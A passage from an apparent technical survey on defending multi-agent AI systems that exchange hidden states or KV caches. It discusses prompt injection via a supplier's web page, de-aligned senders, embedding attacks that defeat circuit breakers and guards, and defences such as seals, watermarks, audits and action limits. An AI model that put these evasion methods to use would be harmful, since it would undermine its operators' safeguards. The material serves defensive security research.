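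where $N$ is the number of teammates and $a$ the number of attackers. With six teammates and one attacker, a random group of three is clean half the time, so the search takes two tries on average. A group of five is clean only one time in six. The vehicle therefore has to choose between more help and a faster check.

*CP-uniGuard* (2025) scores each teammate separately by how well it agrees with the vehicle's own view, and adjusts its rejection threshold as conditions change. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, describes a system that learns how consistent each pair of vehicles usually is and gives less weight to those that don't fit. The system can adapt when the attacker changes tactics.

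All these methods rely on the vehicles observing the same street. Honest vehicles still disagree sometimes. For example, a teammate may see a pedestrian hidden from the receiving vehicle by a parked van, and warnings like this are the main reason to share feature maps. But the vehicles' views overlap enough that an honest teammate agrees with the others about most of what it reports.

### When each specialist holds different evidence

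The company's specialists have much less in common. One has read the contracts and another the web pages, so an honest specialist may be the only one to know that a supplier is about to go bankrupt. Brito and Baquero warn that an honest specialist can look like an outlier because it saw something the others did not.

Their experiments show how much accuracy a system can lose by relying on agreement. When each specialist answered alone and the majority decided, the system got 12 of the 65 questions right, compared with 22 when the coordinator used all the caches. In another test, they removed specialists one at a time. Of the 21 questions the latent system had answered correctly, 10 had at least one specialist whose removal made the answer wrong. A rule that rejects whichever specialist disagrees with the rest could easily remove the one that contributes most to a correct answer.

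Taking a median doesn't make sense for caches from different documents either, because their positions don't correspond. Vehicles align their feature maps before combining them, so the same cell describes the same patch of road in each. But the hundredth position might hold a delivery date in the contracts specialist's cache and part of an advertisement in the web-page specialist's.

Some systems are designed so that the receiver can't see the evidence needed to check a message. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) describes a design in which hospitals keep their patient records private and send each other compact blocks of KV cache to reach a diagnosis.

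A company with no such restriction could have two specialists read every document, at about twice the cost. If one specialist were compromised, the two would disagree, although the company would still have to find out which one was compromised. A second specialist wouldn't help against the supplier's hidden line, because two honest specialists that read the same web page could both pass on the same instruction, and their agreement would make the instruction look more trustworthy.

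## Can the receiving model be trained or corrected to resist hostile vectors?

A company that can't reliably detect hostile vectors could instead try to make its coordinator behave well after receiving one. It could train the coordinator, retrain the mapper, or add a small correction to the cache the mapper produces.

### Training against disturbed internal states

In adversarial training, developers attack a model during training and teach it the right response. Text attacks require a lot of compute because each one takes a long search. Latent adversarial training (LAT) requires much less because it changes the model's hidden states directly.

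Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, trained models this way to resist jailbreaks. For each harmful request $x$, they had a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ and a refusal $y$. If $f$ is the part of the model that turns the request into hidden states and $g$ is the part that turns those into a reply, each round of training has two stages:

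1. Keep the weights fixed and find a disturbance $\delta$, no larger than a set limit $\epsilon$, that makes the harmful answer likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

2. Keep the disturbance fixed and adjust the weights $\theta$ so that the model refuses anyway:

$$\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big)$$

The training disturbed four layers at once and included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. The last column is for refusal training combined with LAT and a similar method that disturbs the input embeddings.

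| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient search for text (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The model lost 2.5 percentage points on MMLU and still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. On Llama 2, the combined method did about as well as adversarial training with text attacks and used over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

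All these attacks used text, so the results show that disturbing vectors in training helps against text jailbreaks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation by proving that, for a simplified transformer, larger disturbances to the embeddings during training give a better guarantee against text attacks.

The benefit of latent adversarial training against vectors is much less certain. Mishra and colleagues' steering succeeded 91% of the time on a model that had undergone it. One likely reason is that the training only covers changes up to a limit $\epsilon$, and someone who can write to a model's states doesn't have to keep the change that small. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that most of these methods use a narrow set of harmful answers, so the model keeps meeting similar attacks,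 and proposes a version that needs no such set.

### How circuit breakers did when others tested them

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a defence called circuit breakers. It trains a model so that when the model starts to produce harmful text, its hidden states are pushed away from their usual values and the harmful reply breaks down.

In the original evaluation of circuit breakers, an attacker who could choose any input embeddings had a success rate of 15.7% against a protected Mistral-7B and 9.6% against a protected Llama-3-8B. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the test with a better version of the same attack, which succeeded on 57.2% and 51.7% of requests. When a request counted as a success if any of 20 replies complied, the rate was 100% for both models, the same as for three models without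 circuit breakers.

The first pair of figures is the fairer comparison because 20 tries help any attack, but an attacker who can try repeatedly can use all 20. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) later reported a 95% success rate against a circuit-breaker model with a single reusable soft prompt. In 2026, *Revisiting JBShield* described testing against attackers who adapt to the defence as a prerequisite for credible safety claims.

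Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks an unrealistically strong test for closed models, where outsiders can send only text. They consider the attacks relevant mostly to open-weight models. If a coordinator is built on an open model and accepts embeddings from other agents, an attacker has the access these attacks require.

### Repairing the channel

The company could leave both models unchanged and retrain the component that connects them. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) studied systems in which a small trained network, called a link, turns the sender's hidden states into input vectors for the receiver. They trained the links only on harmless tasks, without changing the safety-trained agents, then scored each system's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 100.

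| System | Text messages | Links trained on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Chain of three agents | 3.2 | 31.7 |
| Two experts and a summarizer | 12.5 | 20.8 |

In the two-agent system, the chance that the receiver began its reply with a refusal fell from 0.84 with text to 0.29 with the link. Huzaifa and colleagues say this may be because link training rewards finishing the task but not refusing. Attackers who could retrain the links raised the average score from 27.9 to 76.9, again without changing the agents.

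The repair uses the same kind of training, but it penalizes harmful answers and rewards correct answers to ordinary questions. Retraining only the links in this way substantially reduced harmful compliance for every attack and every arrangement of agents in the study. This is a promising remedy for a bad link, but the agents in these systems all had safety training, so the result doesn't show that a repaired link could protect the receiver from a hostile sender.

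Baser and colleagues tested a simpler repair against that threat. They refitted the ridge mapper from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B on a mix of web text and 500 conversations in which a model refuses a harmful request. They then tested it with a de-aligned source model and 283 harmful requests. The share of harmful answers fell from 51.6% with the ordinary mapper to about 32%, still above the target's native rate of 20.5%. The refitted mapper was almost as good on web text, with perplexity rising from 8.36 to at most 8.48.

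The repair therefore removed about 60% of the harm that the de-aligned source had added. The true figure for new requests may be lower, because the calibration data probably contained some of the test requests. It included 300 requests from HarmBench, as many as Baser and colleagues used for testing and development combined in the rest of their study. They explain the remaining harm by noting that the mapper translates whatever the source has encoded, and a de-aligned source has already encoded a decision to comply.

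### Pulling values toward the target's own

Lin and colleagues built VReparo for caches shared between variants of one model. It corrects the cache after the handoff. For each attention head in each layer, it learns a linear map and an offset that move the received values closer to those the target model would have computed. A separate rule sets the strength of the correction so that the target doesn't refuse too many harmless requests.

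Baser and colleagues applied VReparo to translated caches. It worked well when the source was safety-trained. With the web-text ridge mapper on Qwen, it cut the role-play template's success rate from 54.7% to 27.7%, close to the native 26.4%. But when the source was de-aligned, the Qwen target still complied with 26.7% to 56.2% of HarmBench requests, depending on the mapper, compared with 18.8% natively. The Llama target complied with up to 58.8%, compared with 30.0% natively.

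The correction method also had side effects, including a drop in GSM8K accuracy from 42.8% to 5.6% in one Llama setting. When Baser and colleagues tried it on eight backdoored Llama mappers, its own rule left six uncorrected.

VReparo adjusts values but not keys, which may be part of the problem because keys determine what the target attends to. More fundamentally, neither VReparo nor the refitted mapper was trained on attacks. VReparo learns what a benign cache should look like, and the errors in a de-aligned model's cache differ from translation errors.

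### HandoffGuard

Baser and colleagues therefore built HandoffGuard, a correction that trains against a hostile source. They took the idea of a learned transformation from LCGuard, which Asif and colleagues apply on the sender's side to protect privacy, and moved it to the receiver. HandoffGuard works in four steps:

1. The mapper translates the source's cache as usual.
2. For each layer and position, the guard scales the key $k$ and the value $v$ to length one. A matrix $D$ then compresses them to 64 numbers.
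3. The guard passes the 64 numbers through a simple nonlinear function, GELU. A second matrix, $U$, expands the result to full size, and the guard adds it to the original key and value.
4. The target continues from the corrected cache.

The whole correction is

$$[k; v] \leftarrow [k; v] + r\, U\, \mathrm{GELU}\!\left(D\left[\frac{k}{\|k\|};\, \frac{v}{\|v\|}\right]\right)$$

where $r$ is the typical size of the numbers at that position. The guard is small because everything passes through 64 numbers. For the Ministral pair, it has about 10 million parameters, compared with about a billion for the mapper. On long prompts, it takes 4% to 8% of the time the target would need to read the text itself, so the handoff still saves time.

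Training teaches the guard to reproduce the target's native behaviour. Let $y^*$ be the reply that the target $T$ gives when it reads prompt $x$ itself, and let $\hat{C}$ be the translated cache for the same prompt. The guard $G$ learns to minimize

$$\sum_{t \le 32} \mathrm{KL}\Big(P_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \;\Big\|\; P_T(\cdot \mid G(\hat{C}), y^*_{<t})\Big)$$

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, here for each of the first 32 tokens of the reply. The guard thus learns to make the target refuse or answer normally as it otherwise would have. The training data included 400 harmful, 400 harmless and 200 borderline prompts.

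Baser and colleagues trained two versions. The first, p1, was trained on caches from both a safety-trained and a de-aligned source. The second, p2, was trained on those caches plus others from sources whose input embeddings had been slightly perturbed in a way designed to make the target comply, an idea borrowed from latent adversarial training. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that each target answered.

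| Target | Native inference | De-aligned source, no guard | With p1 | With p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (14 billion) | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% |

p1 brings the targets close to their native rates, and p2 takes them below. These are the best results of any correction against a de-aligned source. However, each test used the same de-aligned model as the training, and Baser and colleagues make no claim about others.

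The guard was trained with only one type of mapper. When CacheBridge replaced that mapper, p2 still worked on Llama, but on Qwen it only reduced harmful answers from 55.0% to 33.8%. Retraining it with CacheBridge lowered the rate to 19.6%. Both versions also removed most of the effect of jailbreak templates, except on Llama, where one group of templates succeeded more often with a guard than without one.

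### What the guard costs in refused requests

A guard could stop harmful answers by making the target refuse more prompts of all kinds. Baser and colleagues tested for this with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Target | Refused natively | Refused with p1 | Refused with p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 | 3.2% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.8% | 7.6% | 14.0% |

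p1 costs almost nothing here. It even raised GSM8K accuracy by up to 10 points over the same handoff without a guard, perhaps because learning to match native replies also corrects some translation errors. p2 is much more heavy-handed, and on Llama it refused 87.4% of harmless requests phrased as role-play. Baser and colleagues recommend p1 by default, which seems right for most companies.

### Stopping injections by refusing

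Baser and colleagues then tried the Llama guards on prompt injections, with Meta-SecAlign-8B as the target.

| | No guard | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections followed | 29.6% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Inputs with an injection refused | 7.4% | 24.2% | 94% |
| Clean inputs refused | Not reported | 0% | 18% |

The guards lower the success rate, but they don't restore Meta-SecAlign's defence, under which the model still completes the user's task. With p2, the target almost always refuses the whole request. In the example, the company would get no recommendation, and an attacker could block its analysis by planting an instruction on a page the specialist was likely to read.

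The supplier's instruction might not trigger a refusal. Baser and colleagues suspect that the guards reacted to the test instruction, which told the model to print "Hacked!", because it resembles the harmful requests in the guards' training. An instruction to recommend a particular supplier looks far more innocent. Baser and colleagues leave training a guard on injections to future work.

### Defences that work only while they stay secret

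HandoffGuard's main weakness is against an attacker who has its weights. An attacker who controlled the source and adapted it to p2 raised the rate of harmful answers to 73–88% across the three pairs. Without access to the guard, the same kind of attacker reached only 12.1% on Qwen and 9.2% on Llama, both below the native rates. Baser and colleagues conclude that the guard's weights must stay private.

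Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. A guard's weights are like a key in some respects, because they are small enough to store securely and a company can train a new set in 1,000 steps if the old one leaks. But two guards trained in the same way may well share weaknesses, whereas knowing one cryptographic key doesn't help an attacker guess another. An attacker could therefore follow the published method to train a substitute guard and prepare an attack against that. The test in which the attacker didn't have the weights doesn't rule this out, because that attacker didn't train against any guard.

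Secrecy is also impractical for software that many companies download, since an attacker can download it too. Each company would have to train its own guard and keep it on its own servers.

During the successful attack on p2, the target complied with harmful requests even though its internal sign that a request is harmful was about as strong as in native inference. A de-aligned source normally weakens this sign. A company could perhaps use a monitor to stop the reply whenever the sign is strong, at least until attackers learned to weaken it as well.

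### Could a model learn to distrust states it did not compute?

A model that detected tampering with its hidden states could disregard those states without a separate guard. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested detection in *Steering Awareness*. They added steering vectors for concepts such as "London" to the hidden states of seven models and trained the models to report when this happened. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training, up from 7.9% before training, with no false alarms on clean inputs. The worst model detected 43.3%.

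The models hadn't learned to detect tampering in general. Gemma 2 9B reported most vectors whose directions were similar to those it had been trained on, but only 1% of vectors computed by PCA, the method Wang and colleagues used for most of their detailed results. Training on PCA vectors might fix that, but an attacker could then choose another method.

Noticing a vector didn't help the models resist it. After the training, steering toward a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often in all five models tested. Part of the increase arose because the original models often produced gibberish under strong steering, while the retrained ones gave a fluent wrong answer. The training also weakened refusals. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before the training.

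A coordinator that receives a whole cache has a harder task, because another agent computed all of it, including the legitimate parts. It can't ignore everything another agent computed and still use the specialist's work. It would have to use the facts in the cache without following any instructions there.

That might be possible if the coordinator read the user's task and then attached the specialist's cache to its own. Everything in the attached part would count as data. Published mappers don't support this, and Baser and colleagues doubt it would preserve Meta-SecAlign's defence, because the specialist would still encode the web page.

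The company could instead train the coordinator on attached caches that contain injections, much as Meta-SecAlign does with text. Loos and Eberle's swaps suggest this would take heavy training, because light training left habits such as refusing mostly in the cache. The company might also have to repeat the training whenever it changed a mapper, as Baser and colleagues had to with HandoffGuard on Qwen.

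## Which protections work without reading the message?

Size checks and learned detectors fail against attackers who optimize to evade them, and HandoffGuard fails against an attacker who has its weights. Cryptography is more reliable for part of the problem. It can show who sent a cache and whether anyone has changed it since, without any need to interpret the vectors.

### Sealing the cache

Brito and Baquero built such a check from a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. For each handoff, the sender's software writes a manifest $m$ that lists:

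- the specialist
- the session and the question
- the model
- a hash of the visible statement
- the shape and type of the tensors
- a hash of the whole cache

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing even one bit of the data gives a different hash. The software then computes the tag with a standard method called HMAC:

$$\mathrm{HMAC}_k(m) = H\big((k \oplus p_1) \,\|\, H((k \oplus p_2) \,\|\, m)\big)$$

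Here $k$ is the secret key, $H$ is the hash function SHA-256, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are fixed constants. The coordinator has the same key. It recomputes the hashes and the tag, and rejects the message if anything differs.

Each manifest entry blocks a different substitution. The hash of the cache exposes altered numbers, and the session entry stops an attacker from resending a genuine cache from an earlier question. The hash of the statement prevents someone from pairing a genuine cache with a different statement. The model entry could also prevent the accident described earlier, in which an upgraded model reused its predecessor's cache, as long as the operator gave the two versions different names.

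In tests on actual tensors, the HMAC check rejected a cache with one changed value and caches with the wrong session or key. In a larger test based on records of earlier experiments, it accepted all 774 honest messages and rejected all 295 altered ones. Those experiments had saved only metadata about the caches, not the full tensors, so the larger test shows that the software can tell the recorded messages apart, but not that it hashed 1,069 real caches. HMAC is well studied, though, so a failure would probably have come from a programming mistake.

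The company also has to manage its keys carefully, which Brito and Baquero don't cover. If all the specialists shared one key, a compromised web-page specialist could seal a cache in the name of the contracts specialist.

### When a message fails the check

When a message fails the check, the coordinator can drop it or use the specialist's visible statement instead of the cache. Brito and Baquero tested both policies by treating one specialist's cache as failed for each question. The table gives the number of correct answers, with F1 in brackets.

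| | HiddenBench, 65 questions | HotPotQA, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21 (0.471) | 47 (0.641) |
| White-box attack, no check | 5 (0.119) | 16 (0.252) |
| Drop the failed message | 22 (0.476) | 45 (0.592) |
| Use the visible statement | 12 (0.333) | 46 (0.597) |

Dropping the message restored most or all of the lost accuracy on both benchmarks. Replacing it with the specialist's text statement worked equally well on HotPotQA but much worse on HiddenBench. One possible reason is that HiddenBench specialists often reach the wrong conclusion from their own evidence. They were right only 20% of the time when they answered alone. A coordinator that receives one specialist's conclusion as text and the others' evidence as caches might give the conclusion too much weight.

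A coordinator should use the statement only if it can still verify it. If the tag is valid and the statement's hash matches, the statement is genuine even if the cache's hash is wrong. If the tag is invalid, an attacker may have changed the statement too.

Dropping messages that fail the check also gives a saboteur a simple way to block them. A competitor on the path between the agents could change one bit of the contracts specialist's cache, and the coordinator would then drop it and choose a supplier without information from the contracts. For a decision like this, the company should probably have the specialist resend the cache, and stop the selection if the check keeps failing.

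### A watermark inside the cache

*KVMARK* puts the evidence of origin in the cache itself. Each agent has its own secret key, which selects 16 of the 128 numbers in every key and value vector. The agent adds a small amount $\alpha$ to some of the selected numbers and subtracts it from the others. For attention head $h$, position $s$ and selected number $j$, the value becomes

$$\tilde V_{h,s,j} = V_{h,s,j} + \alpha\,\sigma_{h,s,j}$$

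where $\sigma_{h,s,j}$ is $+1$ or $-1$, as the key dictates. The amount $\alpha$ varies by layer and is larger for keys than for values.

A checker who knows the key multiplies each selected number, $V + \sigma\alpha$, by the same sign $\sigma$. Since $\sigma^2 = 1$, this gives $\sigma V + \alpha$. When the checker averages over many positions, the $\sigma V$ terms mostly cancel and $\alpha$ remains. Without the key, the pattern looks like ordinary variation. Nine statistical tests identified the selected numbers hardly more often than chance.

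The watermark check gives each cache a score and accepts those above 0.01. All 1,500 honest handoffs passed, with scores of at least 0.291, while the highest score with a wrong key was 0.007. So the watermark is good at showing whether a cache originally came from an agent with the right key.

A watermark can show that a cache was marked, but it is much worse at showing that nobody has changed the cache since. *KVMARK* reports 100% detection under every tampering attack in its main tests, but the scores show that the tests detected the surviving watermark, not the tampering.

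| Cache | Score | System's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Compressed to 8-bit numbers | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| Average-difference attack, strength 2 | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Average-difference attack, strength 4 | 0.287 | 1.0% |
| Random noise, strength 4 | 0.036 | 1.0% |

All three attacks changed both keys and values and destroyed the system's accuracy. Every score is still above 0.01, so the coordinator would accept these caches under the paper's own rule.

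A higher threshold would catch the noise, but the strength-2 attack scores higher than harmless compression, so a threshold high enough to catch it would also reject compressed caches. A company that never compresses its caches might do better by comparing each score with the usual score for that handoff, because differences between the three handoffs' average scores seem to account for most of the variation among honest caches.

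*KVMARK* also reports that the watermark identified all 17 altered layers in one attack, without flagging any of the other 19. But that test compared clean and attacked versions of the same caches over 500 problems. A coordinator gets one cache and has no clean copy, so it would find the altered layers less reliably.

The watermark is also slow at present. Marking a 14-token cache took 224 milliseconds and checking it took 154, and both times grow in proportion to the cache's length. At that rate, the roughly 1,900 tokens per question in Brito and Baquero's system would take 30 seconds to mark and 21 to check. Most of this time goes to unoptimized Python code, which developers could speed up considerably.

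An HMAC seal is better for detecting tampering in transit because it fails after any change. The watermark survives compression, whereas a company using seals has to compress the cache before sealing it.

### Can a watermark expose a compromised sender?

*KVMARK* claims to cover the case of a compromised agent that sends a hostile cache with a valid seal, which Brito and Baquero's seal explicitly does not cover. It argues that such an agent can't produce a valid watermark without the secret key. But in the paper's threat model, every agent has a key and marks its own cache. A compromised specialist lacks the other agents' keys, but it can still use its own to mark a hostile cache correctly.

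The claim depends on an additional check for chains of agents. Each agent adds to the cache it inherits without changing what is already there, so the planner's watermark should still be present when the cache reaches the last agent. In the tests, a compromised critic replaced the planner's cache with its own. The check found the planner's watermark in all 500 normal cases but in only 3 of the 500 cases with a replaced cache.

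This exposes an agent that discards its input, but not one that keeps the inherited cache and adds hostile entries. *KVMARK* acknowledges in a footnote that such agents "remain undetectable". A company could get the same protection by having the last agent check the planner's seal on the planner's part of the cache.

The supplier's hidden line passes both checks even though no agent is compromised. The web-page specialist reads the line, computes its cache correctly, and seals or marks the cache with a genuine key. The coordinator correctly concludes that the cache came from the specialist and that nobody changed it on the way. If the supplier controls the specialist, it can send any vectors it likes with an equally valid seal or mark.

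Baser and colleagues still recommend authenticating caches at their source. They also say companies should treat a cache from another agent as untrusted input and test it together with the system that uses it. Authentication narrows the list of suspects after an attack, which helps when the log contains only numbers.

### Reading the original text again

The company can stop relying on the specialist's cache by having the coordinator read the web page itself. This restores the full injection defence of a coordinator hardened with Meta-SecAlign. The company has to fetch the page through a tool it trusts, because a compromised specialist could supply different text.

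Rereading loses the time that the handoff saved. *CacheBridge* measured that time in a full serving system, from when one Qwen3 model hands over to a larger one until the larger model produces its first token.

| Length of text | Rereading | Cache transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | About the same as a transfer | 0.09 s |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.4 s | 0.13 s |
| 32,000 tokens | About 1.8 s | 0.29 s |

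Below about 2,000 tokens, rereading is faster, so the company loses no time by choosing it. Older mappers may not save time at any length. Heo and colleagues found their linear mapper much faster than rereading, but when *CacheBridge* included the time to move and install the cache, the mapper took 2.8 times as long as rereading at 8,000 tokens. These comparisons come from the developers of a competing mapper, who had an interest in the result.

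Rereading adds more delay on a busy server, because requests wait for each other. On a simulated shop assistant, the system handled up to 6.2 requests per second with cache transfer and 3.2 without it. A company that reread everything might therefore need about twice as many servers at peak times.

With short documents, several agents can take longer than a single agent that reads everything. Brito and Baquero also gave all the evidence for each question to a single copy of Qwen3-4B. It took 0.7 seconds per question and answered 18 of 65 correctly, compared with an estimated 2.4 seconds and 22 correct answers for the latent system. A gain of four questions is weak evidence for the handoff if accuracy is the only reason to use it.

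The coordinator could accept the cache for the contracts, which the company trusts more, and read only the suppliers' web pages as text. If the contracts come to 30,000 tokens and the web pages to 2,000, this would keep nearly all the time saved at the speeds above. It should also work with existing mappers, which translate the beginning of a prompt and let the receiving model read the rest. Nobody has tested how much of an injection defence's protection would remain in this arrangement. The results without a mapper suggest that much of it would, because the defended model would compute the keys and values for the untrusted text itself.

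The same measurements show how quickly a seal must be computed. The larger model's cache takes up about 2 GB for 8,000 tokens and 8 GB for 32,000. One processor core can compute SHA-256 at very roughly 2 GB per second, so hashing the shorter cache would take about a second, which is longer than rereading the text. The company would have to split the cache into blocks and hash them in parallel.

### Recomputing a sample

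An auditor could check specialists without slowing down most handoffs. To check a specialist, the auditor needs its approved weights, its proper prompt and a trusted record of what it read. The auditor repeats the specialist's computation and compares the result with the cache the specialist sent. The comparison has to allow for small rounding differences between machines.

Such an audit can expose three attacks that a valid seal would not reveal: a specialist that writes hostile vectors directly, a de-aligned model in the specialist's place, and an instruction to argue for a false answer. The audit can detect them because each one changes the cache.

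If the auditor checks a random share $p$ of all messages, and the attacker sends $n$ hostile ones, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 5\%$, the auditor catches a single attack one time in twenty. The attacker would have to send 14 hostile messages before the chance of being caught at least once passed 50%, and 59 before it passed 95%. An audit like this suits a host that handles thousands of handoffs a day and might cheat regularly. It does little against someone who wants to influence one large contract, so the company should audit every message behind an important decision.

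The auditor can also check part of a cache. The keys and values at one position depend only on the input at that position and the cache before it, so the auditor can recompute them from the earlier entries as sent. But an attacker could change a single position and compute everything after it correctly. Checking 5% of the positions would then catch the change only 5% of the time, and a single vector can carry a lot of information.

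Auditing after the answer takes extra compute but adds no delay. If the coordinator had to wait for the audit of a 5% sample, the delay on a 32,000-token handoff would average under a tenth of a second, assuming the auditor took no longer than the larger model takes to read the text. The sampled handoffs would lose all or most of the time saved. Auditing every message before use makes little sense between copies of one model, because the coordinator could use the auditor's cache instead.

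### Running the specialist on attested hardware

Some processors can prove to another computer what software they are running. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. When the program starts, the chip hashes the code and anything else the program is set to measure, such as the model's weights. The coordinator sends a random number, and the chip signs and returns it with the hash, which shows that the signature is new. If the hash matches an approved version, the coordinator gives the program the key it needs to seal caches.

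Attestation would stop an outside host from swapping in a de-aligned model or rewriting caches, as long as the chip also keeps the program's memory out of the host's reach. It covers every message, unlike a sampled audit. The company has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the approved software, which could contain flaws like the ones in vLLM and SGLang. Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to extract the chip's key. Brito and Baquero leave attestation outside their study, and none of the 2026 experiments on latent messages tested it.

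The proof adds little time, because the specialist needs it only when it starts or renews its key. Encrypting the caches takes longer. For the 32,000-token handoff above, the hardware would have to encrypt and decrypt about 8 GB in well under 1.5 seconds, or the transfer would be no faster than rereading.

Attestation and audits don't help against the hidden instruction on the web page, because the approved model and the auditor both compute a cache that contains it. Rereading is the only method of restoring a known origin that also restores the coordinator's own defences.

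### Limiting what the coordinator may do

The company can also assume that some hostile messages will get through and limit the harm they cause. Limits on actions and data flow differ in what information they require about the coordinator's input.

| Limit | What it has to know | Use with latent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Spending caps, blocked tools, human approval of orders | The requested action | Unchanged |
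| No outside messages after untrusted input | Whether any input was untrusted | Works if every message carries a reliable label |
| Only trusted data may fill certain fields | Where each piece of data came from | Works only for data that leaves the cache as text |

A seal makes labels for whole messages more reliable. The specialist's software can list the message's sources in the manifest, and nobody can then remove the label "outside web page" in transit. A compromised specialist could still omit that label, so the browsing tool should create it.

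Labels for parts of a cache are less useful, because attention may spread content from one position to later ones. If the sender records that positions 500 to 900 came from a web page, later positions may also contain content from that page, but earlier ones won't. The safe rule is therefore to treat everything from the first untrusted position onwards as untrusted. A specialist that reads the contracts before the web page can pass on a cache of the contracts that is free of the page's content, but its conclusions come after the page and so count as untrusted.

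CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, splits the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, so an instruction on a web page can't add a step to the program. The other reads untrusted content, for example to find a price, but can't use any tools. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and checks the company's rules before every tool call.

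This protection would disappear if the model that writes the program loaded the web-page specialist's cache, because that model would then have taken in untrusted content. The company could still let the agents without tools exchange caches with one another. They would have to pass on their result as text, such as a supplier's name from a fixed list, and the software would label it untrusted.

If the coordinator on that side had loaded both the contracts and the web pages, everything it produced would get the label. A price from the signed contract would get the same label as a marketing claim from a supplier's website. To keep the price trusted, the company would need a separate model that reads only the contract and returns the price as text.

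Even with perfect labels, the coordinator has to use what the suppliers publish about themselves, so its recommendation always depends partly on untrusted data. The company can require every price and delivery date in the recommendation to match the contract word for word, and can check this with ordinary software. This check would stop a supplier from winning with an invented price, but the supplier could still influence how the coordinator weighs a low price against a late delivery.
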